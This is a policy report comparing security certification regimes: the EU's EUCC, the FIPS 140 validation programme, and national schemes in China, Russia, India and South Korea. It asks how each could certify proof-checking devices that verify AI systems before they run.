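The list also has to be updated as attackers develop new methods. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) introduced new versions of the rating documents for both domains in December 2025, but certifications already under way could continue with the old versions. Two chips certified in the same month may therefore have been evaluated under different rules, so a buyer comparing them has to check which version the laboratory used.

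### Recognition by law

The EUCC regulation binds every EU member state, and a certificate issued under it is valid throughout the Union. A manufacturer with a certificate from Spain no longer needs the German authority to agree to recognize it, as it did under SOG-IS. Philippe Blot of ENISA recalls in the agency's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025) that the main aim in drafting the scheme was a smooth transition from SOG-IS.

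Each certificate has the label "substantial" or "high", depending on the depth of the vulnerability analysis, which the Common Criteria divide into five grades.

| Label | Grade of vulnerability analysis | What the scheme requires |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 or 2 | Accreditation of the laboratory and the certification body |
| High | 3 | The same, plus authorisation of both by the national authority and regular peer assessment of the certification body |
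| High | 4 or 5 | The same, plus an agreed evaluation method for that kind of product, or the national authority's approval of a special one |

EU law also provides for a "basic" label, but the drafters left it out of the EUCC after what Blot calls intense discussions. The scheme also does not allow manufacturers to assess their own products.

Viou (2026), in a note for the French forum CyberCercle, argues that the labels make assurance easier for buyers to understand because they are tied to the depth of this analysis. The labels are also rather coarse, since "high" covers products tested against anything from an attacker of enhanced-basic ability to the most capable attackers in the standard. The mark on a product must show the grade as well as the label, and another government would want to know the grade of a proof-checking device.

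Before a laboratory can work at the "high" level, the national authority interviews its staff and reviews at least one pilot evaluation. The laboratory must show that it can judge resistance to attackers "with significant skills and resources". Certification bodies go through a similar check. The authority may reuse evidence from the old national schemes, which helps laboratories that already worked under SOG-IS. The new requirements also draw heavily on the old ones. For example, ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of Hardware devices with security boxes* (2023), which sets out what a laboratory in that domain must be able to do, is based on a SOG-IS document.

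Peer assessment is compulsory for this label, unlike in the worldwide Arrangement. At least every five years, a team of assessors reviews the certification body's procedures and normally visits it. If the assessment covers a technical domain, the team also visits the laboratories and interviews evaluators about specific attacks. The team reports to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, made up of representatives of the national authorities. The group can set a deadline for correcting faults and publish a negative opinion if the certification body misses it.

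The regulation does not provide for a negative opinion to end the body's right to issue certificates. The authority in the body's own country decides whether to withdraw its authorisation, and must also check a sample of at least 4% of certificates every year. This system works if the problem is a careless laboratory. But if a government were itself skewing the results, an authority of that same government would first decide whether to act, while the other states would still have to recognise the certificates. Under EU law, the Commission can also take a member state to court, a remedy the Arrangement lacks, but that usually takes years.

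### How a proof-checking device would qualify

A proof-checking device would need grade 4 or 5, because the likely attackers include intelligence services. The EUCC has three routes to those grades.

The first is through a technical domain. A separate security chip could fall under the domain for smart cards and similar devices, and a sealed unit with sensors under the one for devices with security boxes. The Commission's list of recommended protection profiles includes one for a secure subsystem built into a larger chip, which is similar to a checker inside an AI processor.

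A manufacturer could also add the checker to a chip that already has a certificate. The EUCC calls the result a composite product. The laboratory that evaluated the chip must share the relevant information with the one that evaluates the whole device, and the two certification bodies must do the same. The second laboratory would then not have to repeat all the work on the chip.

The domain documents would help a laboratory judge whether someone could extract the device's signing keys or disable its sensors. They were written for payment cards, passports and similar products, so they would probably be little help in finding a false proof that the checker accepts. Blot says that ENISA plans a new technical domain for software, which would set the conditions for certifying software at the highest level of the Common Criteria. If the plan goes ahead, the new domain could supply some of the missing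 methods.

Another route is a protection profile that the Commission has listed for these grades. After the December 2025 amendment, the list had two profiles, both for equipment used in remote electronic signatures. States that wanted a common standard for proof-checking devices could write a third and ask the Commission to list it. Only a public body may certify a profile, unless the national authority approves another body for that particular profile, which is a stricter rule than the one for certifying products. The Commission's stated reason is the profiles' "important and sensitive role as a benchmark". The formal safety rule in a proof-checking device would have a similar role, so the same argument for public control applies to it.

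The last route is an exception for products that no domain or listed profile covers or is likely to cover in the foreseeable future. The certification body can propose its own evaluation method for such a product. The national authority approves or changes the method and informs the European group, which may give an opinion. The authority must take "utmost account" of the opinion but can decide against it.

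The first proof-checking device might well take this route, since nobody has yet agreed on a method for such products. One national authority could then decide how thoroughly to examine the checker, and the whole EU would have to recognise the result. The technical domains were meant to prevent this. It would be safer for the states to agree on the method before anyone applies for a certificate.

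### What became of SOG-IS and the national certificates

The regulation entered into force on 27 February 2024. National schemes ceased to have effect for products that the EUCC covers a year later, on 27 February 2025, but certifications already under way had until 27 February 2026 to finish. ENISA's *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025) reported on 2 April 2025 that France's ANSSI had issued the first two certificates under the new scheme.

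By late 2026, a new Common Criteria certificate from an EU country is an EUCC certificate. Older ones are still around. ANSSI's catalogue covers products certified under either the EUCC or SOG-IS, and a national certificate issued in the last weeks of the transition could run until early 2031 if it has the usual five-year term. If the certification body reviews and replaces such a certificate, the replacement must follow the EUCC.

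The regulation ended the national schemes but not the SOG-IS agreement itself. Inside the EU, the agreement now serves mainly to support the older certificates. It may stay relevant for longer in Norway, which signed it but is not an EU member.

The EUCC will keep changing too. Blot says the work of maintaining schemes was "clearly underrated". By the end of 2025, the EUCC was on its second amendment and a third was in preparation. The EU is also revising the Cybersecurity Act, the law the scheme is based on.

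### The dispute over commercial certification bodies

The EUCC allows a country to have several certification bodies, which can be private companies. The worldwide Arrangement excludes purely commercial bodies, as SOG-IS did from 2010. A company can run a national scheme if a government backs it, as TrustCB does in the Netherlands, but it cannot take part if it answers only to its accreditor and customers. When the EUCC replaced the national schemes, it was therefore unclear whether the Arrangement's other members would have to recognise all European certificates.

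The reason for the objection is in the 2010 agreement, which states that recognition needs "mutual trust and understanding between governmental organisations" as well as compliance with standards. If the Japanese authority doubts a German certificate, it can call BSI, which has its own reputation to protect and expects Japan to recognise its other certificates. A private body may care more about keeping its customers. If several compete for the same manufacturers, each has a reason to be lenient, and a manufacturer can choose among them.

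In Europe, a commercial certification body needs accreditation, and at the "high" assurance level it also needs the national authority's authorisation and must pass peer assessments. This is more supervision than the Arrangement requires of its own government bodies after admission. Having more certification bodies also allows more products to be handled. The 1999 SOG-IS text already allowed several certification bodies in one country.

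The two sides reached a compromise in 2025 under which a government may choose whether to oversee each EUCC certificate. The Arrangement's mark, which shows that a certificate qualifies for recognition by the other members, can be removed without invalidating the EUCC certificate.

A chip could therefore lose its mark and still be fully certified throughout the EU, but buyers in countries such as Japan or Canada would no longer have the Arrangement's assurance about it. This gives manufacturers that export outside Europe a reason to ask for government oversight, which those selling only within the EU do not need. BSI is a government agency, so the problem does not arise for certificates like the Infineon chip's.

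The compromise keeps both systems running without settling who was right. For proof-checking devices, governments outside Europe would probably insist on the government oversight that is optional here. They might also want the power to remove the mark, which would let them withdraw their trust from one device without leaving the arrangement. However, a device in a European data centre would keep its legal status there even after governments elsewhere had stopped trusting it.

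### A quick evaluation that France and Germany share

Two states with similar skills can agree on deeper recognition between themselves. France and Germany recognise each other's certificates from a much shorter evaluation, in which the laboratory has a fixed amount of time. According to ANSSI and BSI (2022), the French agency introduced this type of certification more than ten years earlier to make it easier for manufacturers to get a first certificate, by cutting the paperwork and testing the parts that matter most to security. BSI followed with its own scheme in 2021, and the two agencies signed a recognition agreement in June 2022. The heads of both agencies signed a new version of the agreement on 15 May 2024 (ANSSI, 2024).

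ANSSI and BSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2024) sets the default effort for an evaluation at 25 person-days, plus 10 if cryptography is essential to the product's security. The first figure must normally stay between 15 and 50. The manufacturer may not change the product during the evaluation, even to fix a bug. Both agencies follow a common European standard and meet at least once a year to compare their methods and difficulties.

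As in SOG-IS, the agreement excludes purely commercial certification bodies and is not legally binding, and either side can stop recognising a certificate if the two sides cannot settle a disagreement. Either can also leave with four weeks' notice. The 2024 version had a two-year term that ended in May 2026, and the agencies intended to make it permanent if the cooperation proved fruitful.

Even after many years of working together, ANSSI and BSI do not recognise all of each other's certificates. Each agency may refuse a certificate for a kind of product if the agency requires a special national method for that kind. In ANSSI and BSI's *Exemptions from Recognition* (2024), Germany excludes certificates that France issues under its special methods for cloud services and mobile apps. It also excludes all certificates for smart metering products, for which BSI has its own technical guideline.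 France lists no general exemptions.

The smart meters, which are part of a country's energy supply, are the most informative case. Germany kept its own requirements for them even though it trusted French evaluators with many other products. Governments may well consider AI data centres at least as sensitive. If so, even close allies could agree on how to evaluate a proof-checking device and still insist on national tests.

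### Agreements with countries outside Europe

SOG-IS was open only to members of the EU and of the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland. The EUCC can in principle extend further. A country outside the EU that wants its certificates recognised there can conclude an agreement with the Union if it meets certain conditions. The main ones are that it has:

- a public supervisory authority that is independent of the bodies it supervises and can investigate and punish them;
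- an independent accreditation body that works to equivalent standards;
- procedures for handling complaints, with an effective legal remedy;
- the capacity to report vulnerabilities that nobody had previously detected, and a procedure for managing and disclosing them;
- a way to share information with EU authorities about certificates that may not comply.

For the "high" label, the country also needs a public certification authority with procedures equivalent to the European ones, and the two sides must set up a joint mechanism equivalent to peer assessment. The country does not have to adopt EU law, so the EU accepts that states under different laws could recognise each other's deep evaluations.

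The United States is the obvious candidate. In August 2025 it and the EU committed to negotiating mutual recognition in cybersecurity, but this did not oblige either side to recognise any additional certificates. Until an agreement is in force, the EU has to recognise American Common Criteria certificates only as far as the worldwide Arrangement requires.

The talks could also affect the Arrangement. The European Commission wrote in 2024 that the new agreements should replace similar ones already in place, and that member states could continue their existing arrangements with other countries "for a limited period", but it gave no end date. If the EU dealt with each partner separately, each would have to meet the EU's conditions on its own, and countries with no deep evaluation of their own might get less recognition than they have now.

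China could formally apply on the same terms. The hardest condition for any rival would probably be the one on vulnerabilities. A state that finds an unknown flaw in a widely used chip can report it or keep it for its intelligence service. States that recognise each other's evaluations of proof-checking devices would have to trust each other to report such flaws, and a peer assessment team that visits every five years has no good way to check whether they do.

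## One validation programme that other countries borrow: FIPS 140

Recognition agreements work only if each member trusts the others' evaluators. The United States and Canada avoid this problem for cryptographic modules by sending every laboratory's report to the same reviewers. A cryptographic module is a chip, circuit board or piece of software that encrypts data, signs messages and protects keys. Modules are tested against FIPS 140, a US federal standard whose current version is FIPS 140-3. The programme calls certification "validation".

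The US standards institute NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the programme together. According to ECSEC Lab's *CMVP Testing*, the programme began in 1995 to help both governments buy secure cryptographic products. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* reports more than 5,000 validated modules.

### The case for a single reviewer

Members of the worldwide Arrangement have struggled to make their certificates comparable. Under FIPS 140, two laboratories may judge the same feature differently, but the same reviewers see both reports and can correct one of them. The participating governments don't need to follow each other's certifications or inspect each other's certification bodies.

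Manufacturers also have less freedom under FIPS 140-3 than under the Common Criteria, where they can choose what to claim. A module must meet every FIPS 140-3 requirement that applies to its type and level.

Buyers need to check only one public list. They ask for a certificate number, then compare the version and operating environment with those on the certificate. US federal agencies must do this whenever they use cryptography to protect sensitive information, and they cannot waive the rule. NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as plain text. Canada is less strict, with its Cyber Centre recommending that departments use only validated products, according to *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline*, an article by Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing keys and certificates.

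The drawback is that a mistake by the reviewers affects everyone who relies on the list, and no second authority is there to disagree.

### From algorithm test to public list

The cryptographic module for the programming language Go went through the whole process in 2026. The company Geomys maintains the validation and reported on its progress in Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026). The main steps are:

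1. **Algorithm testing.** The module processes a large set of test inputs, and its outputs must match the correct ones. NIST then issues an algorithm certificate. The one for the Go module has 3,366 rows, because it covers many algorithms on many combinations of operating system and processor.
2. **Entropy validation.** NIST examines the source of randomness from which the module makes its keys. An attacker can guess a key if the randomness behind it is poor.
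3. **Laboratory testing.** An independent laboratory tests the module against the standard and writes a report. The manufacturer supplies a security policy, a public document that explains what the module does and how to operate it. NVLAP, NIST's accreditation programme, accredits the laboratories.
4. **Government review.** The laboratory pays a fee and waits for reviewers to become available. They send comments, which the laboratory resolves with the manufacturer, sometimes over several rounds.
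5. **Listing.** NIST publishes the certificate. The module normally stays on the active list for five years.

In February, the Go module had passed its algorithm and functional tests but was stuck at the second step. NIST wanted data that the laboratory had not asked Geomys to collect. Geomys complained that the new test procedures did not appear to be public, so it had to rely on the laboratory's guidance.

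The module is now listed as certificate 5581, which expires on 12 November 2031. The government review therefore took less than nine months. NIST lists the module at level 1 and marks physical security as not applicable because the module is software. The entry also carries a warning that there is no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside.

### What levels 3 and 4 demand of hardware

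FIPS 140-3 has four security levels. They are unrelated to the seven levels of the Common Criteria, so FIPS level 4 does not correspond to EAL4.

| Level | Physical protection | Who may operate the module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production quality, nothing special | No authentication required |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show whether somebody has tampered | Users authenticate in a role, such as administrator |
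| 3 | A strong enclosure, with circuits that detect an opened cover and erase the keys | Each user authenticates individually |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and triggers erasure | Each user authenticates with more than one factor |

Attackers can also make a chip misbehave by overheating it or changing its voltage. A level 3 module must either react to such conditions or pass tests showing that they don't compromise it, while a level 4 module must react.

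The rules on erasure are the most relevant for a proof-checking device. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) summarised them in *暗号モジュール試験及び認証制度の動向* (2014), a presentation on the international version of the standard. At levels 2 and 3, the module must signal that it has finished erasing. At level 4, erasure must start at once, be impossible to interrupt, and finish too quickly for anyone to recover secrets in the meantime. The module must erase even its encrypted keys and return to its factory state.

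Tegmark and Omohundro proposed much the same protection for their device, so laboratories already have a standard for testing this part.

A module's overall level is the lowest level it reaches in any area, so a strong enclosure cannot make up for weak authentication. Certificates also list results for individual areas, which hardware buyers should read.

FIPS 140 validation could show that a proof-checking device checks signatures correctly and protects its keys, but not that it rejects false proofs. A manufacturer that builds a validated module into a larger product may claim only that the product contains a validated module. The laboratory tests against fixed requirements, whereas a demanding Common Criteria evaluation includes an open-ended search for ways to break the product. States would need to add requirements for the proof checker, or combine FIPS validation with a deeper evaluation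 of the whole device.

### How an American standard became an international one

According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, FIPS 140-3 refers to the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for its security requirements and to a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, for the tests. It contains no security requirements of its own.

The international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, came from the American one. According to IPA's *暗号モジュール試験及び認証制度に関するQ&A* (2018), a guide for applicants, the first edition, in 2006, was based on FIPS 140-2. The 2012 edition grew out of a draft of FIPS 140-3, which international experts discussed and changed. The United States adopted that edition in 2019.

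Other countries can therefore build a programme on the same standard. But NIST publishes a series of documents that list where the North American programme departs from the standard, and it keeps its own list of approved algorithms. As a result, two programmes that use the same standard can reach different results for the same module.

### Borrowing without reciprocity

Most foreign manufacturers encounter FIPS 140 through their customers. For example, US government data may be protected by a German company's key-storage device in an American cloud service, or by an Indian encryption product on a defence supplier's network. US defence contractors must pass the requirement down to subcontractors, including foreign ones, that handle the relevant information.

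Some industries also use the list without any obligation to the US government. Keyfactor cites the rules for payment processors and for certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. Under both sets of rules, FIPS 140 level 3 is one way to show that a key-storage device is good enough. These industries rely on FIPS 140 results because doing so saves them from running their own evaluation programme.

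The United States and Canada do not have to recognise certificates from the countries that borrow FIPS 140. A bank in Singapore can require a FIPS certificate, but this does not oblige a US agency to accept a module that Singapore's authorities have tested. IPA states that its programme and the North American one do not recognise each other's certificates.

The United States and Canada, by contrast, share one programme and one set of certificates. This is not mutual recognition either, because neither government issues a certificate that the other then recognises.

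The programme is open to manufacturers from any country, but validation does not guarantee acceptance. In 2018 Congress restricted federal agencies from doing business with certain named companies. NIST said in its *Archived Notices* that it would keep validating any company's modules, but that federal agencies might still be barred from buying a validated product. Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras named in the law, had a module under review in November 2026, presumably because it wants the certificate for customers outside the US government.

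Foreign laboratories can also do the testing, but the final decision stays in North America. In December 2008, ECSEC Lab in Japan became the first laboratory in Asia to receive NVLAP accreditation for this work, according to its *Cryptographic Module Testing*.

### Similar programmes in Japan and South Korea

Japan started its own programme in 2006 and now bases it on ISO/IEC 19790. IPA calls it equivalent to the North American programme. The closest thing to a joint arrangement is shared testing. A laboratory accredited by both programmes, such as ECSEC Lab, can test a module once and submit the results to both. Each programme then decides for itself whether to issue a certificate.

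This saves the manufacturer a second round of testing, and neither government has to trust the other's judgement. Rival states could use the same approach for proof-checking devices if they could agree on a laboratory.

Japan has also borrowed American results at the lower level of algorithm tests. IPA's *Cryptographic Module Validation List* (2008) includes a software library validated in 2013 for a company in Islamabad. The library's algorithm certificates all came from the North American programme. An algorithm test has one right answer for each input, so a foreign result is fairly easy to trust.

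The two programmes still differ in ways that would complicate full recognition. Japan approves the encryption algorithms Camellia and KCipher-2 (IPA, 2018), which are not on the American list. Japanese certificates also have no expiry date, while North American ones normally last five years.

Few manufacturers used the Japanese programme. The latest certificate on its list is number 23, from December 2020, for a chip that encrypts data in Canon printers. IPA stopped taking applications for module validation on 1 April 2024, though it still checks algorithms. In *Japan Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, IPA calls the suspension temporary and gives no reason for it. IPA had not announced a restart when it last updated the page in August 2025.

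South Korea's programme, also based on the international standard, is doing better. The National Intelligence Service oversees it, and the country has its own rules on algorithms. Validation gives manufacturers access to public-sector customers. ETNews reported in 2021 that KCS had gained this access when its video encryption chip passed at level 2. In 2023 the Korean agencies launched an online service where companies can track their applications and test modules in advance, according to Asia Business Daily's *KISA Provides 'Online Cryptographic Module Validation Management and Pre-Validation Service'*. The programme was still adding modules when Kookmin University (2025) announced a level 2 listing for a hardware module.

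Korean companies still need to get their products on the American list to sell them to the US government. Samsung and SK hynix, Korea's two big makers of memory chips, both had several products in the North American queue in November 2026.

The main difference between the two countries seems to be demand. South Korea's public sector gives manufacturers a reason to seek a national certificate. A Japanese manufacturer could get more from a FIPS certificate than from a national one, because the FIPS certificate opens the much larger American market and many private buyers also accept it.

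### The changeover of September 2026

NIST stopped taking new modules under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, in 2022. Keyfactor reports that all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the historical list on 21 September 2026. Agencies may keep using these modules in existing systems but should not buy them for new ones. If NIST revokes a certificate, however, agencies must stop using the module.

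Putting old certificates on a historical list avoids a sudden gap in protection. This would be riskier for proof-checking devices, because an old device with a known weakness could keep approving AI systems for years.

The changeover also left buyers with fewer modules for new systems. In April 2026 NIST counted more than 1,000 active modules under the two standards. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found 854 records under FIPS 140-3 in December, only 23 of which covered the main new algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

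### One queue for everyone

According to NIST, 181 modules were in the government stage of the process on 30 November 2026. Two days earlier, a further 226 were still at the laboratories, some of them since March 2024. The laboratory figure comes from a separate list that NIST publishes for manufacturers who want to advertise their progress.

Keyfactor estimates that validation takes 18 to 30 months from start to finish. Hurst gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Its developers released a version with the new quantum-resistant algorithms in April 2025, and the validated module followed about 19 months later. Companies that build OpenSSL into their products still had to test and release their own updates. A buyer who needs validated cryptography can therefore face a deadline for adopting the new algorithms with no suitable product to buy.

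Some of the delay comes from the laboratories. NIST shows the status of 172 of the 181 modules. Of these, 69 were under review, 19 were waiting for the government to deal with a laboratory's response to comments, and 52 were waiting for the laboratory to answer. More reviewers would help with the first two groups but do little for the third.

NIST has tried to shorten the queue. In June 2024 it began issuing interim validations, which last two years instead of five, for modules submitted before 2024. It is also trying to automate validation. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe tools that would let organisations test their own products and send the results directly to NIST, but the project was still at the demonstration stage in March. *New Publication*, from NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, invited comments on a draft guide until June.

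A computer can test an algorithm automatically by comparing its outputs with the right answers. Automated tests could also check that a proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, although no set of test proofs can show that it will reject every invalid one. Nobody can automate an attack on a sealed enclosure in the same way, so a laboratory would still need to test the hardware.

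A long queue is particularly awkward when a proof checker needs an urgent repair, because operators would have to wait for the repaired version to be certified or use it uncertified. Other ways of organising certification also cause delays, but with a single programme the manufacturer cannot take the repaired version elsewhere.

### Rules that the borrowers do not make

Borrowers also have no vote on the rules. At the end of 2017, NIST withdrew its approval for some older ways of encrypting keys and moved the certificates of modules that used them from the active list to the historical list. A foreign company that required an active certificate had to follow the change even if it disagreed.

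A larger change will come from NIST's plan to replace algorithms that a quantum computer could break, set out in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), after 2030 the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which much of the internet relies on. Users may still run a deprecated algorithm at their own risk. This decision has good technical reasons, but foreign users of the list will follow an American timetable.

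Good faith is a further worry, because NIST once approved a random-number generator that it later withdrew amid evidence of a back door.

Defenders of the programme can answer that its requirements come from an international standard and that NIST invites public comment on its drafts. US agencies also rely on the same modules to protect their own data, so the government has a strong reason to keep the standard high. A country or company that borrows the list is free to stop using it if it loses confidence in it.

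These answers are reasonable for ordinary encryption but weaker for hardware that decides which AI systems may run. FIPS 140-3 refers to a fixed edition of the international standard, so other countries cannot change the American rules by revising the standard. The right to leave is less useful to a state that has no evaluators of its own, and Japan's experience suggests that a national programme is hard to sustain beside a dominant foreign one.

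A state that wanted a say over proof-checking devices would need to share in the reviews and rule-making, as Canada does for FIPS 140. The United States has shared that programme for 31 years, but only with Canada, a close ally. A single programme for AI hardware would have to extend the same trust to governments that spy on each other, or else expect them to rely on validations they had no say in. China, for one, would be unlikely to accept the second arrangement.

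## National certification with no duty to recognise others

A state can also certify hardware for its own territory without recognising anyone else's certificates. China and Russia do this for security products and cryptography. India and South Korea belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement but require further domestic tests for some equipment. Trading partners have complained about such rules for almost twenty years, often at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

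### The case for testing at home

The main argument for this policy is that a country that installs a router suffers the damage if a foreign laboratory misses a flaw in it, or keeps quiet about one because its government says to. The laboratory's home state may even gain. Certificates carry no warranty, and the worldwide Arrangement has no penalties. A government responsible for its country's security therefore cannot leave the judgement to a rival, however competent the rival's laboratories are.

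Chinese officials have argued along these lines. According to a US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks (2008), Liu Weijun of CNCA, China's certification authority, told an American official that information security is in China's economic, social and political interests. China's *Provisions on the Administration of Compulsory Product Certification* (AQSIQ, 2009) put national security first among the purposes of compulsory certification.

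Testing at home also builds skill, because a country that examines every imported firewall has to train people who can take firewalls apart. It can then call on them when something goes wrong. A state with its own programme can choose its own algorithms and decide when to replace them, which foreign users of the FIPS 140 list cannot do.

Defenders of home testing can add that the United States does much the same, since its federal agencies cannot use a foreign certificate in place of FIPS 140 validation.

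Duplicate tests cost money, and a small country may lack laboratories that can examine an advanced chip. A government can also use national certification rules to protect its own companies or inspect foreign designs. ECIPE, a think tank that favours free trade, wrote in *China's Technology Protectionism and Its Non-negotiable Rationales* that China imposes more trade barriers and information security restrictions than any other country "by a vast margin". Outsiders have trouble telling a security motive from a commercial one, and a government can have both.

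### China

From 1997, China's Ministry of Public Security had to review products designed to protect information systems before their makers could sell them in China, according to the law firm Covington's *3 Ways Cybersecurity Law in China Is About to Change* (2016). Covington says the review dealt largely with how the products functioned.

China's current rules come from a joint announcement by five agencies (2023). Since 1 July 2023, a company may sell or supply security products listed in an official catalogue only after a qualified institution has certified them or tested them against mandatory national standards. Only institutions on a government list qualify, so a foreign certificate cannot replace this step. The agencies wrote that they wanted to promote mutual recognition of results and avoid duplicate tests. They seem to have meant recognition among Chinese authorities, since the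 same announcement abolished the public security ministry's separate sales licence.

The catalogue covers 38 kinds of product, according to SESEC (2023), a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Four of them are large pieces of network equipment, which the catalogue itself (2023) defines by size. A rack server, for example, is included if it has at least eight central processors with at least 14 cores each, and at least 256 gigabytes of memory. A typical AI server has only two central processors in addition to its AI chips, so it would fall below this threshold. A proof-checking device might still count as one of the specialised security products that make up the rest of the catalogue.

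CNCA's certification rules (2023) require a laboratory test of the product type and further checks after certification. Each model or version normally needs its own certification. The certification body specifies which documents the manufacturer must hand over, so it partly determines how much the manufacturer discloses.

China has separate rules for cryptography. In *China's Transitional Review Mechanism* (WTO, 2009), the European Communities complained that only approved Chinese companies could make and sell products whose core function was encryption. Even foreign-owned companies established in China could not get a licence, and the government and state-owned enterprises could buy only certified products. China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, provides for equal treatment of foreign-owned companies. It also forbids officials to demand source code from makers of commercial cryptography,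 the Chinese term for encryption that does not protect state secrets.

An order of the State Cryptography Administration (2023) requires operators of important networks to protect them with commercial cryptography and to have its use assessed regularly. Operators must still use assessors that the Administration has approved.

China is stricter still about what its own offices buy. Under a workstation procurement standard issued with the Ministry of Finance and MIIT's *关于印发《工作站政府采购需求标准（2023 年版）》的通知* (2024), Party and government bodies from the township level upwards must require processors and operating systems that meet a "secure and reliable" assessment. Other public buyers may omit this requirement.

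### Russia

Two security agencies issue certificates in Russia. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control certifies products such as firewalls and secure operating systems, and the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, certifies encryption. Laboratories in Russia do the testing. Russia uses a version of the Common Criteria as a national standard, but it is not a member of the Recognition Arrangement and so has no duty under it to recognise foreign certificates.

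Reuters reported in June 2017 that Cisco, IBM and SAP had allowed reviews of the source code of some security products so that they could sell them in Russia. Examiners read the code in secure rooms and could not take it away. Symantec had stopped cooperating because it thought one of the laboratories doing the reviews was too close to the Russian government.

The tests no longer matter for many Western manufacturers. Since January 2025, a presidential decree of May 2022 has barred government bodies and other important organisations from using security products from countries that Russia calls unfriendly.

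### India

India has separate rules for telecom equipment and surveillance cameras, and a certificate under the Arrangement does not satisfy them. Telecom equipment needs a certificate from the Department of Telecommunications, based on tests in laboratories the department has designated. A government centre in Bengaluru adds security requirements for some kinds of equipment.

India's camera rules took effect in April 2025. Reuters reported the following month that makers of internet-connected cameras had to submit hardware, software and source code to government laboratories. The rules apply to cameras for sale to anyone, not just to the government. According to Reuters, manufacturers asked for more time, but the ministry refused, saying the policy dealt with a real security problem. Indian officials were worried mainly about Chinese cameras, but the rules also apply to companies from friendly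 countries, such as Hanwha of South Korea and Motorola Solutions of the United States.

### South Korea

South Korea's National Intelligence Service runs a security verification for network and security products bought by public bodies. A foreign Common Criteria certificate does not always exempt a product from this verification.

Korean public institutions must use network equipment whose encryption the country's intelligence service has certified, according to the US government's annual report on trade barriers, quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026). The service certifies only the Korean algorithms ARIA and SEED, not AES, which most of the world uses. American manufacturers therefore have to develop a separate product for Korea. The report acknowledges that both Korean algorithms comply with ISO standards.

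The complaint partly applies to the United States too, since NIST's list of approved algorithms leaves out ARIA and SEED, and a US agency therefore cannot rely on them to protect sensitive data. The difference is mostly market size. Two Belgian cryptographers won the open international competition that produced AES, and manufacturers everywhere already build it into their products.

South Korea belongs to the Arrangement but still requires a national test of the part that matters most to its intelligence service. A state could do the same with proof-checking devices, recognising foreign evaluations of the casing and sensors but insisting on examining the keys and signatures itself.

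### China's attempt to make certification compulsory, 2007 to 2010

In August 2007 China notified the WTO of 13 draft regulations, each covering a different kind of information-security product. *China Demands Computer Encryption Codes From Cyber Security Firms* (2010) lists the 13 kinds, which include firewalls, secure routers, secure databases, anti-spam products and the operating systems of smartcard chips. No such product would be allowed on the Chinese market without a certificate.

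An announcement in early 2008 set the starting date at 1 May 2009. China Law & Practice's *Computer Security Rules Stir Debate* (2008) dates the announcement to 28 January, while the US government said CNCA issued it on 3 March.

The United States objected that China's plan would have covered ordinary commercial sales as well as government purchases. In *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (WTO, 2008), the US delegation argued that other countries required such tests only for products used in sensitive government and national security applications. A US trade official told Chinese counterparts in July 2008 that trade in the products was worth several billion dollars, according to a cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

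Manufacturers worried about delays and the exposure of their secrets. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported in *China drops controversial 'trade barrier' for IT products* that certification would require factory visits and tests in government-approved laboratories, and could take 100 days or more. EICTA, a European trade body whose members included Cisco, Microsoft and Intel, complained that China was relying on national standards even though global ones existed.

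The fear about secrets had some basis. The Japan Machinery Center (2009), an exporters' organisation, found that none of the 13 sets of rules mentioned source code. But the set for smartcard operating systems required an evaluation at EAL4 with additions, and the Chinese evaluation centre reportedly required source code at that level and above. The Center could not tell whether the other 12 would lead to the same requirement in practice. A Common Criteria laboratory in Germany also reads part of the implementation at EAL4, so the Chinese requirement was not unusual in itself. The exporters worried that compulsory disclosure could give others easy access to Japan's strategic technology.

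China answered some of these concerns. Liu said that the notification had followed WTO procedure and that the plan fitted the China Compulsory Certificate, the safety mark China already required for many products. Another official said that one aim was a single set of standards, one certification and one mark for the affected products, which would have simplified certification for companies that had to satisfy several agencies.

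In November 2008 Japan asked that foreign certification bodies be able to work under China's compulsory certification scheme. According to the *Seventh Annual Transitional Review Mandated in Paragraph 18* (WTO, 2008), the Chinese delegate replied that they could qualify only through agreements with the Chinese government or agreements that it recognised. China had signed 20 such agreements with agencies or certification bodies from 15 countries or regions. These covered matters such as factory inspections and the recognition of test results, and they applied to compulsory certification in general rather than to security products specifically.

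By then China had begun to make concessions. Vice Premier Wang Qishan promised in September 2008 to delay the final regulations while Chinese and foreign experts discussed them. On 29 April 2009, two days before the planned start, three Chinese agencies announced that the requirement would apply only to products sold to the government, and only from 1 May 2010. The wording was so unclear that Pinsent Masons asked CNCA to confirm the narrower scope, which it did.

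The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2009) welcomed the change but remained "very concerned" about the rules for government purchases. The European Communities feared that the rules would also bind state-owned companies in energy, telecommunications, banking and insurance, and asked China to confirm that they would not. Japan asked China to withdraw the scheme altogether, without success.

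The narrower scheme went ahead in May 2010. According to Milton's *How Do China's Information Security Laws Affect You?*, state agencies had to buy security products with the mark, and the mark was voluntary for other products, although local requirements sometimes made it necessary.

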